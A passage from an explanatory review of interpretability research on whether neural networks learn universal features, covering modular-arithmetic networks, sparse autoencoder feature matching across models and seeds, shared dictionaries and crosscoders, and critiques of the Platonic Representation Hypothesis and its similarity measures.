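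That evidence is good for the first layer. The researchers fitted waves to the neurons of transformers and simpler networks with one to four layers, under many training settings, and could usually replace the neurons with the fitted waves without losing accuracy. In later layers of the transformers, they also had to include waves that depend on the sum of the two numbers. When the modulus was 66, networks more often learned frequencies that give exact cosets than ones that don't, as expected if the networks use cosets where they can.

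The networks' first-layer neurons have the same form, and the networks all combine several frequencies. They differ in which frequencies they use, and the shared algorithm is defined without specifying how they calculate with them. The paper only conjectures that the idea extends to all groups. For reorderings, it relies on Stander and colleagues' coset explanation, which Wu and colleagues had already found incomplete.

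### Discs and doughnuts

A later paper by many of the same researchers, *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), challenges the distinction between Clock and Pizza more directly. It groups the first-layer neurons by frequency and examines the shape that each group's activations form before ReLU, over every pair of inputs.

Their theorem again assumes simple neurons. It also requires the positions of a neuron's two waves, known as phases, to vary randomly over a continuous range and to follow the same distribution for both inputs. There are then two possibilities:

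- If each neuron has the same phase for both inputs, the activations depend on only two quantities, cos a + cos b and sin a + sin b, where a and b now stand for the angles of the two numbers. These are the coordinates of the Pizza midpoint, multiplied by two, so the activations form a filled disc.
- If the two phases are independent, the activations depend on cos a, sin a, cos b and sin b separately, and form a torus, the surface of a doughnut.

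The Clock method should produce a circle by adding the angles, but neither possibility is a circle. To see which shape occurs in practice, the researchers downloaded the example Clock and Pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In the frequency groups they examined, two dimensions captured more than 99 per cent of the variation in both networks, and the shape was a disc in each. This is strong evidence that the example Clock network does not work quite as Zhong and colleagues described, at least at this stage.

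They then trained hundreds of networks of four designs: the two transformers, a simple network that adds the coordinates of the two numbers, and one that keeps the numbers separate. For each neuron, they recorded which pair of inputs activated it most. If a neuron's phases match, that pair should be two equal numbers. The distributions for the two transformers were very similar, only about 0.02 to 0.03 apart on a scale where identical distributions score zero. Both were about 0.2 from the network that keeps the numbers separate, which usually formed a torus. An automatic count of the holes in each shape (a disc has none, while a torus has two independent loops and a hollow interior) gave much the same result.

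Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that their results "restore the possibility that the universality hypothesis is true", because the networks of Zhong and colleagues no longer count as a counterexample. The evidence for the first layer largely supports this modest claim. But they also write that the two transformers are very close under all metrics, and their own figures contradict this. Zhong and colleagues had a test of how scores respond to a change in either number. On that test, the distance between the two transformers was 0.78, which Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues label a very strong difference in their table. The transformers can therefore have nearly the same shape in the first layer and still differ in how their outputs depend on the inputs.

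The claim that all four designs are universal also depends on treating a disc and a torus as the same kind of object. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues justify this by noting that the disc is a flattened torus, and they suggest that networks may learn either a universal shape or a projection of it. But another projection of the same torus is a circle that records only the first number, which would be useless for addition. Sharing a family of shapes is therefore a looser form of agreement than sharing an algorithm, and it is debatable whether agreement this general supports the universality hypothesis or leaves it with little content.

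## Do features found by sparse autoencoders match across models?

Few neurons in a language model have a close counterpart in another model, perhaps because many of them respond to a mixture of unrelated things. Researchers hoped that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) would separate these mixtures and reveal shared features that can't be seen in single neurons. Their studies have found considerable overlap between the features of different models. But even two SAEs trained on the same model differ in many of their features, which makes it hard to measure how well features match across models.

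### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites activations

An SAE is a small network that researchers train on the activations of a finished model. It learns a dictionary of features, each with its own direction in the layer's activations, and the dictionary is usually much larger than the layer. Wang and colleagues used 24,576 features for layers of 768 units. The SAE processes each set of activations x in two steps:

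1. For every feature, the encoder takes a weighted sum of the activations, adds a constant and replaces a negative result with zero. This gives the feature's strength, fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ).
2. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction dᵢ by its strength and adds up the results: x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Training pushes x̂ towards x while keeping most of the strengths at zero. Some SAEs do this with an L1 penalty, which grows with the total strength of all the features. Others, known as TopK SAEs, keep only the k strongest features and set the rest to zero.

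Suppose a layer has two units, and an SAE's dictionary contains the directions (0.8, 0.6) for French text, (1, 0) for dates and (0, 1) for chemical names. The activations (2.8, 0.6) then equal 1 × French + 2 × dates. The first unit responds to both French text and dates, but the SAE lists them separately. But the same activations also equal 2.8 × dates + 0.6 × chemical names. An L1 penalty favours the first version because its coefficients sum to 3 instead of 3.4, while a TopK SAE that may use two features has the same loss for both. So even a perfect reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the SAE has found the features the model uses.

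### A transformer beside a Mamba model

SAEs work on any layer of activations, so researchers can use them to compare models that have no neurons in common. Wang and colleagues applied them to Pythia-160M, a transformer, and a Mamba model with 130 million parameters, both trained on the same text with the same tokenizer. They trained an SAE on every layer of each model, ran a million tokens through both models, and recorded each Pythia feature's highest correlation with any Mamba feature.

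One baseline was a second Pythia model trained from another seed. A further comparison used two sets of SAEs trained on the same Pythia model, so any disagreement between them had to come from the SAEs.

| What differs from the first set of Pythia SAEs | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Only the training of the SAEs | 0.81 |
| The model's seed as well | 0.76 |
| The architecture as well (Mamba) | 0.74 |

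Most of the gap between 0.74 and a perfect 1 is therefore already present when both SAEs describe the same model. Changing the architecture lowered the average by only 0.02 beyond the effect of changing the seed. For more than 60 per cent of Pythia features, the best match in Mamba was about as good as the best match in the second Pythia. Wang and colleagues found almost no similarity when they compared the neurons of Pythia and Mamba directly, so the SAEs revealed similarities that the neuron comparison missed.

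The comparison slightly favours Mamba, because its 24 layers offer twice as many candidates for each match as Pythia's 12. The average also covers large differences between kinds of feature. Matches with a correlation near 1 were mostly simple features that respond to a single token, such as a punctuation mark or a prefix. Features for broader themes usually scored between 0.3 and 0.8. Wang and colleagues suggest that two such features can share a theme but respond most strongly to different examples of it. GPT-4o, the language model that rated the features, labelled most of those scoring below about 0.2 as uninterpretable.

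Matched features also appeared at similar relative depths. For example, the counterpart of a feature in layer 5 of Pythia was most likely to be around layer 10 of Mamba.

Wang and colleagues then looked at how Mamba does the job of an induction circuit, given that it has no attention heads. Suppose again that a model reads "red lamp green chair red" and should predict "lamp". Wang and colleagues replaced parts of Mamba's activations with those from a sequence that had another word in place of "lamp", and watched how much the score for "lamp" fell. They traced the mechanism to three steps:

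1. In layer 17, a component that mixes each token with the few before it combines "red" and "lamp".
2. The layer writes this combination into its running state at the next token, "green".
3. When "red" appears again, the model uses it to retrieve "lamp" from the state.

A transformer stores the same information at "lamp" itself and reads it from there at the final "red". Mamba could in principle also write to its state at "lamp", and Wang and colleagues don't know why it does so one token later. They saw the same delay in an early look at the sentence-completion task about Mary and John. The two models seem to share an algorithm but implement it with different parts, although Wang and colleagues judged the similarity by inspection and did not measure it.

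### Are the features arranged alike?

Two models might arrange their features in the same way even if few individual features match exactly. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this in three steps. They paired each feature in one model with the most correlated feature in the other. They then discarded pairs that respond mainly to punctuation, spaces or similar tokens, pairs whose top five tokens had no keyword in common, and features that shared a partner. Finally, they compared the directions of the remaining features using two measures:

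- SVCCA rotates and stretches the two sets of directions to line them up as well as possible, then averages the correlations that result.
- Representational similarity analysis (RSA) lists the distances between all pairs of features within each model and correlates the two lists.

The control was to shuffle the feature pairs and compute the scores again. Between layer 11 of the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 and layer 21 of the 9-billion-parameter version, the SVCCA score was 0.70 for the real pairs and 0.009 for the shuffled ones. The RSA scores were 0.195 and 0.0004.

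Lan and colleagues paired features by their activity and then compared their directions, so the pairing method does not guarantee a high score. The shuffled scores also rule out chance. But SVCCA can stretch one model's feature space to fit the other's, so its score can be high even when the distances between features differ. RSA compares those distances directly, and its much lower score means that they agree only weakly.

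The results also cover a minority of features, because filtering left only 10 to 30 per cent of the pairs in most comparisons. Removing the punctuation pairs raised the scores considerably. In a comparison of Llama 3 with Llama 3.1, which kept only 7 per cent of the pairs, SVCCA fell to 0.3. The models are also closely related and come from the same developer. Lan and colleagues conclude that models share similar groups of features rather than whole feature spaces.

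They then compared features for particular subjects. Between two Pythia models, 24 features for emotions scored 0.83 on SVCCA, compared with 0.15 for shuffled pairs. Features for countries scored 0.72 between the Pythia models but only 0.39 between two generations of Gemma, which was not significantly different from the 0.17 for shuffled pairs. Small groups of features are easier to align by chance, so each score is meaningful only when compared with the score for its shuffled pairs.

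### Two dictionaries for one model

The average of 0.81 for two SAEs on the same model suggested that SAEs themselves add some variation. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found much more variation using a stricter test. The paper compared two TopK SAEs with 32,768 features each, trained on one layer of Pythia-160M. Both were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights.

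Each feature has encoder weights and decoder weights. Paulo and Belrose found the best one-to-one matching of features once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder weights. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.) Among 32,768 random directions in a layer of this size, the closest to a given feature would have a similarity of only about 0.16, so chance would not explain a match at 0.7.

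By this test, the two SAEs shared 42 per cent of their features. For SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent. Even when nine SAEs were trained on Pythia from different seeds, about 35 per cent of the features in an average SAE appeared in none of the other eight.

Many of the unshared features are interpretable. Paulo and Belrose had a language model describe each feature and tested how well the description predicted when the feature was active. Features that appeared with more seeds tended to score higher, but many that appeared with only one seed also scored well. One of these responds to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, while its nearest partner in the other SAE responds to fragments of words. A researcher who trains only one SAE will therefore miss some interpretable features.

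How much two SAEs agree depends on their design and training. Agreement fell as the dictionary grew and as more features could be active at once, and it rose with longer training. SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed with each other more than TopK SAEs did. This helps explain why earlier studies of GPT-2, with smaller L1 dictionaries, found that over 90 per cent of features were shared. Wang and colleagues also used an L1 penalty and accepted each feature's best match by activity, however weak, so their 0.81 doesn't contradict the 42 per cent.

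Using the same random seed to train different SAEs can make their features seem to match better than they otherwise would. Paulo and Belrose learned that Google DeepMind had used the same seed for every SAE in Gemma Scope, its public collection for the Gemma 2 models. They suspect this explains why another study could match features so well between neighbouring layers of those models.

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up a model's activations but should not be treated as a complete list of the features the model uses. The evidence supports this for the kinds of SAE they tested, but it doesn't settle whether the model has no single correct set of features or has one that SAEs don't reliably find.

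### Different features in the same region

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) suggests that SAEs differ less than a count of matching features implies. The paper compared SAEs across many seeds, models, layers and dictionary sizes. Features that recurred across seeds accounted for most of the SAEs' ability to reconstruct activations and preserve the model's predictions. The other features each had little effect and mostly responded to rare surface details of the text. These unstable features didn't recur individually, but they lay within regions of the activation space that recurred across seeds.

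For example, suppose one SAE describes a three-dimensional space with the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another uses (2, 2, −1)/3, (−1, 2, 2)/3 and (2, −1, 2)/3. The directions within each set are perpendicular, and both sets span the same space. But no direction in one set has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with any direction in the other, so Paulo and Belrose's test would count all six features as unshared.

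Some of the disagreement between seeds may therefore arise because the autoencoders choose different directions to describe the same representation. The universality claim would then apply to regions containing several features rather than to individual features. Two models could share a region even if none of the features within it had a counterpart, but a researcher could no longer expect to find a particular feature from one model in the other. The small individual effect of unstable features is also weaker evidence than it seems, because overlapping features can partly compensate when a researcher removes one.

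More training data might also make SAEs agree. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference trained on 500 million. They used the same test for shared features as Paulo and Belrose. In Gemma 2 2B, the results were:

| Training tokens | Features shared with the reference, TopK type | Features shared with the reference, L1 type |
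|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

Reconstruction quality was close to the reference's much earlier, even with 5 million training tokens. An SAE can therefore rebuild activations well while most of its features are still unsettled. For example, one feature of an SAE trained on 5 million tokens responded to medical topics, especially cancer, but its partner in the reference responded to mathematical expressions and code.

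Ghosh and colleagues also proved that SAEs trained on different amounts of data will converge on the same features under four conditions. The SAEs must have the same objective, the data must represent that objective faithfully, and training must get close to the best solution. The fourth condition, identifiability, is that the best solution is unique apart from the order of the features. More data can help with the second condition, but it cannot satisfy the fourth if several sets of features do equally well.

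The experiment can't show whether the fourth condition holds, because it compares different amounts of data rather than different seeds. Two of the three example pairs in the paper have the same position in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless the SAEs started from the same weights. Agreement between seeds could well be lower. Paulo and Belrose's SAEs for Pythia shared only 42 per cent of their features, even though they had trained on 16 times as much text as the 500-million-token reference.

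### What this means for comparing models

If two SAEs trained on the same model share 42 per cent of their features, SAEs trained on two identical models would also share about 42 per cent. An overlap of 40 per cent between two different models would therefore be close to the most that this method can detect. Without the same-model comparison, a reader might take 40 per cent to mean that the models differ in most respects.

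Wang and colleagues' study is more convincing than most because it includes this comparison. Another sensible approach would be to train several SAEs on each model, keep only the features that recur, and match those across models. This would reduce the variation that the SAEs add but leave out any real feature that SAEs find only occasionally.

SAEs can also make models look more alike than they are. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied SAEs to transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing from text. Automated scores for how well the features can be described did not distinguish these transformers from trained ones.

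One likely reason is that text has structure before any model processes it. A random network still turns every comma into the same starting activations, so an SAE can find a direction for commas. Two random networks could both have comma features that correlate strongly on the same text. That correlation would come from the text, so it wouldn't be evidence about what networks learn in training.

This matters for Wang and colleagues' results because their best matches were mostly features for single tokens. They didn't try matching SAEs trained on random networks, so it is unclear how much of the 0.74 comes from training. The features for broader themes have lower scores, but they are better evidence that models learn similar things because a random network is much less likely to have them.

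### One dictionary for several models

Researchers can avoid matching features between separate SAEs by training a single dictionary on several models, so that each feature has the same index in all of them. The method in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* picks one vision model at random for each batch of images, encodes the chosen model's activations, and trains a separate decoder for each model to reconstruct that model's own activations from the encoding.

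Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, trained a shared dictionary for four language models of about a billion parameters from different developers: Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3. The models split text into different tokens, so Ognev and colleagues first cut it into stretches that end at a token boundary in all four. Training then repeats the following steps:

1. Each model's own encoder converts its activations into strengths for the shared features.
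2. Half the time, the models vote on which 128 features to use. The rest of the time, one model chosen at random decides for all of them.
3. Each model's decoder reconstructs that model's activations from its own strengths, and also from the strengths that the other models assigned.

The shared dictionary explained 96.6 per cent as much of the variance in the activations as separate SAEs did. When 128 features were selected separately for each model, an average of about 59 per token were the same in all four. A typical feature's strength had a correlation of about 0.79 between models, 1.8 times the correlation for separate SAEs that Ognev and colleagues matched afterwards.

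In *One Adapter Pair per Model*, Kim, Mun and Han (2026) trained adapters that translate the activations of Llama, Qwen3, SmolLM2 and Falcon3 models into a common space of 3,072 dimensions, then trained one SAE on that space. For each piece of text, they took the 32 strongest features from each of two models and computed the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either. The overlap was between 0.59 and 0.61 for every pair of these models, which means that about 24 of the 32 features were shared. Two random sets would have an overlap of about 0.001.

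### Found or imposed?

These methods partly train for high agreement. Kim and colleagues' adapters learn to place the same text from different models close together and to keep different texts apart. An SAE trained on the result would have to give similar features for the same text even if the original activations had little in common. Kim and colleagues also chose their models by testing how well a simple linear map could translate each candidate's activations into those of a Llama model. The models they kept scored at least 90 per cent at finding the matching text, while those they rejected scored 5 per cent or less. The overlap of about 0.6 was therefore measured on models already known to be compatible, and the rejected models are arguably the more interesting cases for universality.

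Ognev and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem. They test whether the same features are active across models, with correlated strengths and the same meaning. Their training directly encourages the first two, so meaning is more independent evidence. When a description clearly fitted a feature in at least one model, it also fitted fairly well in the others, scoring 0.85 on average against a cut-off of 0.9 for a clear fit. But only about a tenth of the descriptions passed that cut-off, a similar share to that for ordinary SAEs.

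The features' functions matched less closely across models. Ognev and colleagues measured how well each feature reflects the model's input and how strongly it influences the output. These scores correlated between models at only about 0.5. A feature can thus respond to the same contexts in two models but affect their outputs differently.

The researchers regard adding new models as a test that avoids the problem of training for agreement. They froze the dictionary and trained only a new encoder and decoder for each new model. Models left out of the original training reached about 97 to 98 per cent of the reconstruction quality of their own separate SAEs. The new encoder still learns to select the features that the original models selected, so training imposes some agreement here too. But training can't guarantee that a simple encoder will work so well, so the information behind the shared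 features must be present in the new model in a form that is easy to extract.

That finding is real, but it is weaker than the claim that the models learned the same features. All the models process the same text, and any good model has to represent much of the same information about it. Attaching a random network to the frozen dictionary would help separate the two claims. If the random network also did well, the result would mostly reflect the text.

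The share of features that appear universal also depends on how the shared dictionary is trained. Ognev and colleagues compared their new kind of dictionary with two earlier kinds, using the same four models and data. All four models used most features in the new dictionary about equally, while most features in the other two belonged almost entirely to one model in at least one pair.

Kim and colleagues provide some evidence that doesn't depend on counting features. They took activations from halfway through one model, translated them through the common space, and fed them into the upper layers of another model. The resulting predictions matched the second model's own for 72 to 88 per cent of tokens, even though they hadn't trained the adapters for this task. When they passed a Llama model's activations to Qwen's upper layers, the combined model produced text identifying itself as Qwen. The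 middle layers of these models therefore hold information about the text that is similar enough for another model to use, while the later layers turn it into different answers.

### Crosscoders and features that look unique

Shared dictionaries can also make the opposite error. A crosscoder is a dictionary trained on two or more sets of activations at once, and researchers mostly use it to compare a model with a further-trained version. Each feature has one strength but a separate direction vector for each model. Researchers treat a feature as shared if its vector is long in both models, and as unique to one model if its vector is close to zero in the other.

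Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, identify an artefact of the L1 penalty that makes shared features look unique to one model. For each feature in a crosscoder, the penalty is the feature's strength multiplied by the total length of its directions. Suppose both models have a feature for questions, with strength 1 and a direction of length 1 in each. The penalty is 1 × (1 + 1) = 2 for a single shared entry and 1 + 1 = 2 for two separate entries, one for each model, so it does not favour representing the feature as shared. The penalty can also shrink a direction to zero in a model where the feature is present but weak.

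Minder and colleagues compared the L1 crosscoder with one that uses BatchTopK, which limits how many entries can be active on average. Two separate entries use up twice as much of that limit as one shared entry, so training favours the shared version. They applied both methods to Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, which started from the same weights and should share most of their features. For models trained independently, nobody knows in advance how much overlap to expect, so it would be much harder to notice that an L1 crosscoder had exaggerated the differences.

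### The same code concepts at different depths

*What, Where, and How* compares Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B using a fixed list of programming concepts, such as loops and imports, with 58 for Python and 57 for Rust. It doesn't use learned dictionaries, because features from separate SAEs have no built-in correspondence. For each concept, the study ran prompts that use it in many different ways and recorded which neurons were active in all of them. It then removed neurons that were also active when the keyword appeared without its usual function, such as the word "for" inside a comment. The share of neurons left over measures how much of the model's response is specific to the concept.

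The concepts with the most neurons of their own were largely the same in both models, with rank correlations of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. But the share of concept-specific neurons peaked around layers 17 to 19 in Qwen and at layers 6 and 7 in DeepSeek. Each model handled both languages at similar depths, so the difference seems to come from the models rather than the code.

This contrasts with Wang and colleagues' finding that matched features appear at similar relative depths in Pythia and Mamba. Those two models were trained on the same text, whereas Qwen and DeepSeek come from different companies and differ in many ways besides architecture. Training data might therefore affect where features form more than architecture does, although comparing two pairs of models can't establish this.

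The method may also account for part of the gap. It counts a neuron as active if its output is above 0.5 or below −0.5, with the same cut-off in every layer of both models. Activations can be larger in one model or layer than in another for reasons unrelated to code, and in Qwen's late layers nearly all neurons passed the cut-off. Repeating the measurement with a cut-off adjusted to each layer would show whether the gap of about 12 layers is real. Until then, researchers who find code structure in one model's early layers have good reason to look for the same concepts in another model, but not to assume they will be at the same depth.

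## Do whole representations become more alike as models grow?

Instead of matching features one at a time, researchers can compare whole layers by checking whether two models treat the same pairs of inputs as similar, as Mehrer and colleagues did with image networks. By this standard, large models often look more alike than small ones, even when one was trained only on images and the other only on text. But part of the apparent trend arises because model size itself affects the score, and the rest depends on which measure researchers use.

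### Two measures of similarity between layers

Suppose that three networks each have a layer of two units, and that they give these activations for four inputs:

| Input | Layer A | Layer B | Layer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | (3, 2) | (1, 5) | (2, 3) |
| Cat | (3, −2) | (5, 1) | (2, −3) |
| Truck | (−3, 2) | (−5, −1) | (−2, 3) |
| Bicycle | (−3, −2) | (−1, −5) | (−2, −3) |

In layer A, one unit separates animals from vehicles and the other separates large things from small ones. Layer B is a rotated and enlarged copy of A, so each of its units mixes the two properties. Layer C has the same two features as A, but size is the stronger of the two.

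Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the layers' overall geometry. Let X and Y be the tables of activations for two layers, with a row for each input and a column for each unit, after subtracting each column's average. In its linear form,

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖M‖² is the sum of the squares of all the entries in a table M. CKA is 1 if one layer is a rotated or uniformly enlarged copy of the other, and 0 if no unit in one has any linear relation to a unit in the other. Layers A and B therefore score 1. For A and C the calculation is (24² + 24²) / (36² + 16²), or about 0.74.

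Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap uses only the information about which inputs are closest to each other. For each input i, let N_X(i) be the k other inputs nearest to it in the first layer and N_Y(i) the k nearest in the second. Over n inputs,

overlap = (1/n) × Σᵢ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k

With k = 1, the horse's nearest neighbour is the cat in both A and B, and the truck's is the bicycle, so the overlap between A and B is 1. In C, the horse is closest to the truck and the cat to the bicycle, so the overlap between A and C is 0.

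Both measures can thus give a perfect score to two layers with no unit in common, and a lower score to two layers with exactly the same features. They can also compare a vision model with a language model if each image has a caption. Researchers find an image's neighbours in the vision model and its caption's neighbours in the language model, then count how many image-caption pairs appear in both sets.

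### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data, for different purposes and even in different modalities are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only shadows on the wall. Images and text are like shadows of the same world, and the hypothesis is that better models recover more of that world.

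Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models. They counted how many of 19 image-classification tasks each model's representation could solve, grouped the models by that number, and measured neighbour overlap within each group. The groups that solved more tasks had more similar representations. However, 60 of the 78 models used one of two standard designs, and within each design every model had trained on a different set of images, many of them synthetic. The weaker models may therefore differ partly because they trained on different images.

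Huh and colleagues compared vision models with language models using 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, with k set to 10. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours overlapped with those of the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. Language models that overlapped more with vision also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics.

The highest overlap in this comparison was only 0.16, meaning that on average the models agreed on fewer than two neighbours out of ten. Chance would give about 0.01, so the models clearly have something in common. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining disagreement is noise or a major difference.

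They propose three reasons why representations might converge:

- **Many tasks.** Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few, so models that learn to do more have fewer options.
- **Greater capacity.** If there is a best representation, a larger network is more likely to be able to express it and to come close to it in training.
- **A preference for simple solutions.** Deep networks tend to learn simple ways of fitting their data. Huh and colleagues suggest that this tendency gets stronger with size, which would steer large networks towards the same solution.

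These explanations are plausible, but the experiments don't distinguish between them, because all three predict that larger and better models will be more alike. The second assumes that a single best representation exists. The first gives no reason to expect convergence on a narrow task, as Huh and colleagues acknowledge. Networks that learn only to combine the elements of one mathematical group can therefore differ between random seeds without contradicting the hypothesis.

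Huh and colleagues also offer a mathematical account of what the models might be converging on. They imagine a world of separate events, in which every picture and every caption corresponds to exactly one event. A model in this world learns to distinguish observations that occur close together in time from random pairs. Under certain conditions, the similarity that it assigns to observations a and b will equal, apart from a constant,

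log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

This quantity, the pointwise mutual information, measures how much more often a and b occur together than they would by chance. Pictures of a and b occur together as often as captions of them do, so a vision model and a language model would end up with the same similarities. Huh and colleagues illustrated this by deriving one arrangement of colours from how often they appear near each other in photographs and another from language models. Both arrangements roughly matched how people perceive colours.

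Real pictures and captions don't correspond one to one. Few captions describe every object in a scene, and no photograph conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", an example from Huh and colleagues. They accept that two models can't reach the same representation if they have access to fundamentally different information. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that different models arrange their inputs in similar ways but rejects the Platonic explanation. It argues that the probability distribution over events is not itself a representation, so representations can't converge on it.

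### How width and depth inflate the scores

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that similarity scores can rise with model size even if the models have nothing in common. One cause is width, the number of units in a layer.

Suppose two layers have d units each, and all their activations over n inputs are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The sample covariance between a unit in one layer and a unit in the other is zero on average, but in any one sample it will be slightly above or below zero. Gröger and colleagues prove that its expected square is 1/(n − 1). CKA adds these squares over all d² pairs of units, so instead of cancelling out, the errors add up to an expected total of d²/(n − 1).

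CKA then divides this total by a measure of how strongly the units vary and correlate within each layer. If the activations follow a normal distribution, the divisor is about d(n + d)/(n − 1), so the score for two unrelated layers is about

d² / (d(n + d)) = d / (n + d)

With 1,000 inputs, the similarity score between two layers of random activations is 0.43 when each layer has 768 units and 0.80 when each has 4,096. In a very wide layer, random activations put almost every input at the same distance from every other, so two such layers look alike because their patterns of distances are nearly the same.

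Real activations are not independent random numbers, so their baseline will differ from this formula's. Gröger and colleagues therefore also tested pairs of trained vision models from the same family, which differed in width but not in design or training data. On 1,024 images, the score a pair could reach by chance rose with the two models' total width (correlation of 0.88).

Neighbour overlap hardly has this problem. If two layers are unrelated, each of an input's k nearest neighbours in one layer has a k/(n − 1) chance of being among its k nearest neighbours in the other, where n is the number of inputs. The expected overlap is therefore k/(n − 1), however wide the layers are. For k = 10 and n = 1,000, it is about 0.01.

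Depth affects both measures. Nobody knows in advance which layers of two models correspond, so Huh and colleagues compared every layer of one with every layer of the other and reported the highest score. This raises the score by chance, just as taking the best match among many units does. With M pairs of layers, the probability that any of them exceeds a given score is at most M times the probability for one pair. If the chance scores vary roughly normally with standard deviation σ, the highest should on average be no more than about σ√(2 ln M) above the mean, as with single units. This limit is about 3.2 standard deviations for two 12-layer models, which have 144 pairs of layers, and about 3.9 for two 48-layer models, which have 2,304. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so there are fewer independent comparisons and the real increase is smaller. But larger models are usually both wider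 and deeper, and both width and depth can produce a false trend towards convergence.

### What remains after the correction

To remove both effects, Gröger and colleagues used a permutation test, which extends the shuffled baseline for single units to whole layers:

1. Compute the similarity of every pair of layers and keep the highest score.
2. Shuffle the captions so that each image has a random one. Use the same shuffle for every layer, then find the highest score again.
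3. Repeat the second step several hundred times.
4. Find the threshold that only about 5 per cent of the scores exceed.
5. Subtract the threshold from the real score and divide by 1 minus the threshold. Any score below the threshold becomes 0.

For example, suppose two small models score 0.50 with a threshold of 0.40, and two large ones score 0.60 with a threshold of 0.52. Both corrected scores are about 0.17, so the apparent increase in similarity disappears.

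Gröger and colleagues applied the test to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same 1,024 images and captions as Huh and colleagues. For each measure, they calculated how strongly the similarity scores correlated with the language models' ability.

| Measure | Correlation before the test | Correlation after the test |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA, which already adjusts for width | 0.65 | −0.01 |
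| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

They conclude that the trend in global measures largely disappears, while agreement on which inputs are neighbours still increases with ability. "Largely" is fair, since a correlation of 0.45 is weaker but not negligible. All 204 pairs remained more similar than chance on both kinds of measure. Vision and language models therefore share some overall geometry, but there is little evidence that they share more of it as they improve.

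The correction weakens the original argument less than one might expect, because Huh and colleagues had tried CKA, found only "a very weak trend", and relied on neighbour overlap instead. They reasoned that the exact similarity of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) likewise finds that performance is linked to similarity only when similarity is measured by neighbour overlap. The evidence for convergence therefore depends heavily on one kind of measure.

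Gröger and colleagues also tried a version of CKA that gives weight only to very close inputs and is sensitive to their exact distances. After correction, it showed no similarity between vision and language models. The same inputs are close together in both kinds of model, but how close they are differs. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker claim, the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods. Two layers with the same overall geometry would also have the same neighbourhoods, but the reverse doesn't follow.

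### Is the agreement only local?

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this conclusion mixes up two differences between the measures. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on numerical similarities. Either difference could explain why their results differ.

To separate the two, You and colleagues built a global measure that ignores exact distances. For each model, they link the closest pair of inputs, then the next closest, and so on, skipping any link that would join inputs already in the same group. This gives a minimum spanning tree, which connects n inputs with n − 1 links. The score is the share of links that appear in both models' trees.

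For the same 204 pairs of models, the tree score also stayed above chance after the permutation test and generally rose with model size. Its rank correlation with the neighbour score was 0.968. You et al. then gave less weight to a shared neighbour or link if the two models disagreed about its length. At a moderate setting, where a 10 per cent difference in length reduces the weight to about 0.39, the neighbour score fell to 39 per cent of its original value and the tree score to 35 per cent. Stricter settings must lower the scores, so the fall alone is weak evidence, but the trend with model size also flattened. They conclude that models converge on which inputs are related, both locally and globally, but much less on the distances between them.

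The second part of that conclusion agrees with Gröger and colleagues and now has better support. The first part is less certain because a spanning tree is largely local. It always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree. Two models that agree on nearest neighbours will therefore agree on much of the tree, which may explain most of the 0.968. You and colleagues acknowledge that the tree captures only one form of global structure.

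### Larger collections and newer models

How similar an input's nearest neighbours are to it depends on how many inputs there are to choose from. Among 1,024 images, the ten nearest are the closest 1 per cent, and they may have little in common with the original beyond a broad category. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the comparison with up to 15 million images and captions. For one vision model and one language model, the overlap between their ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008.

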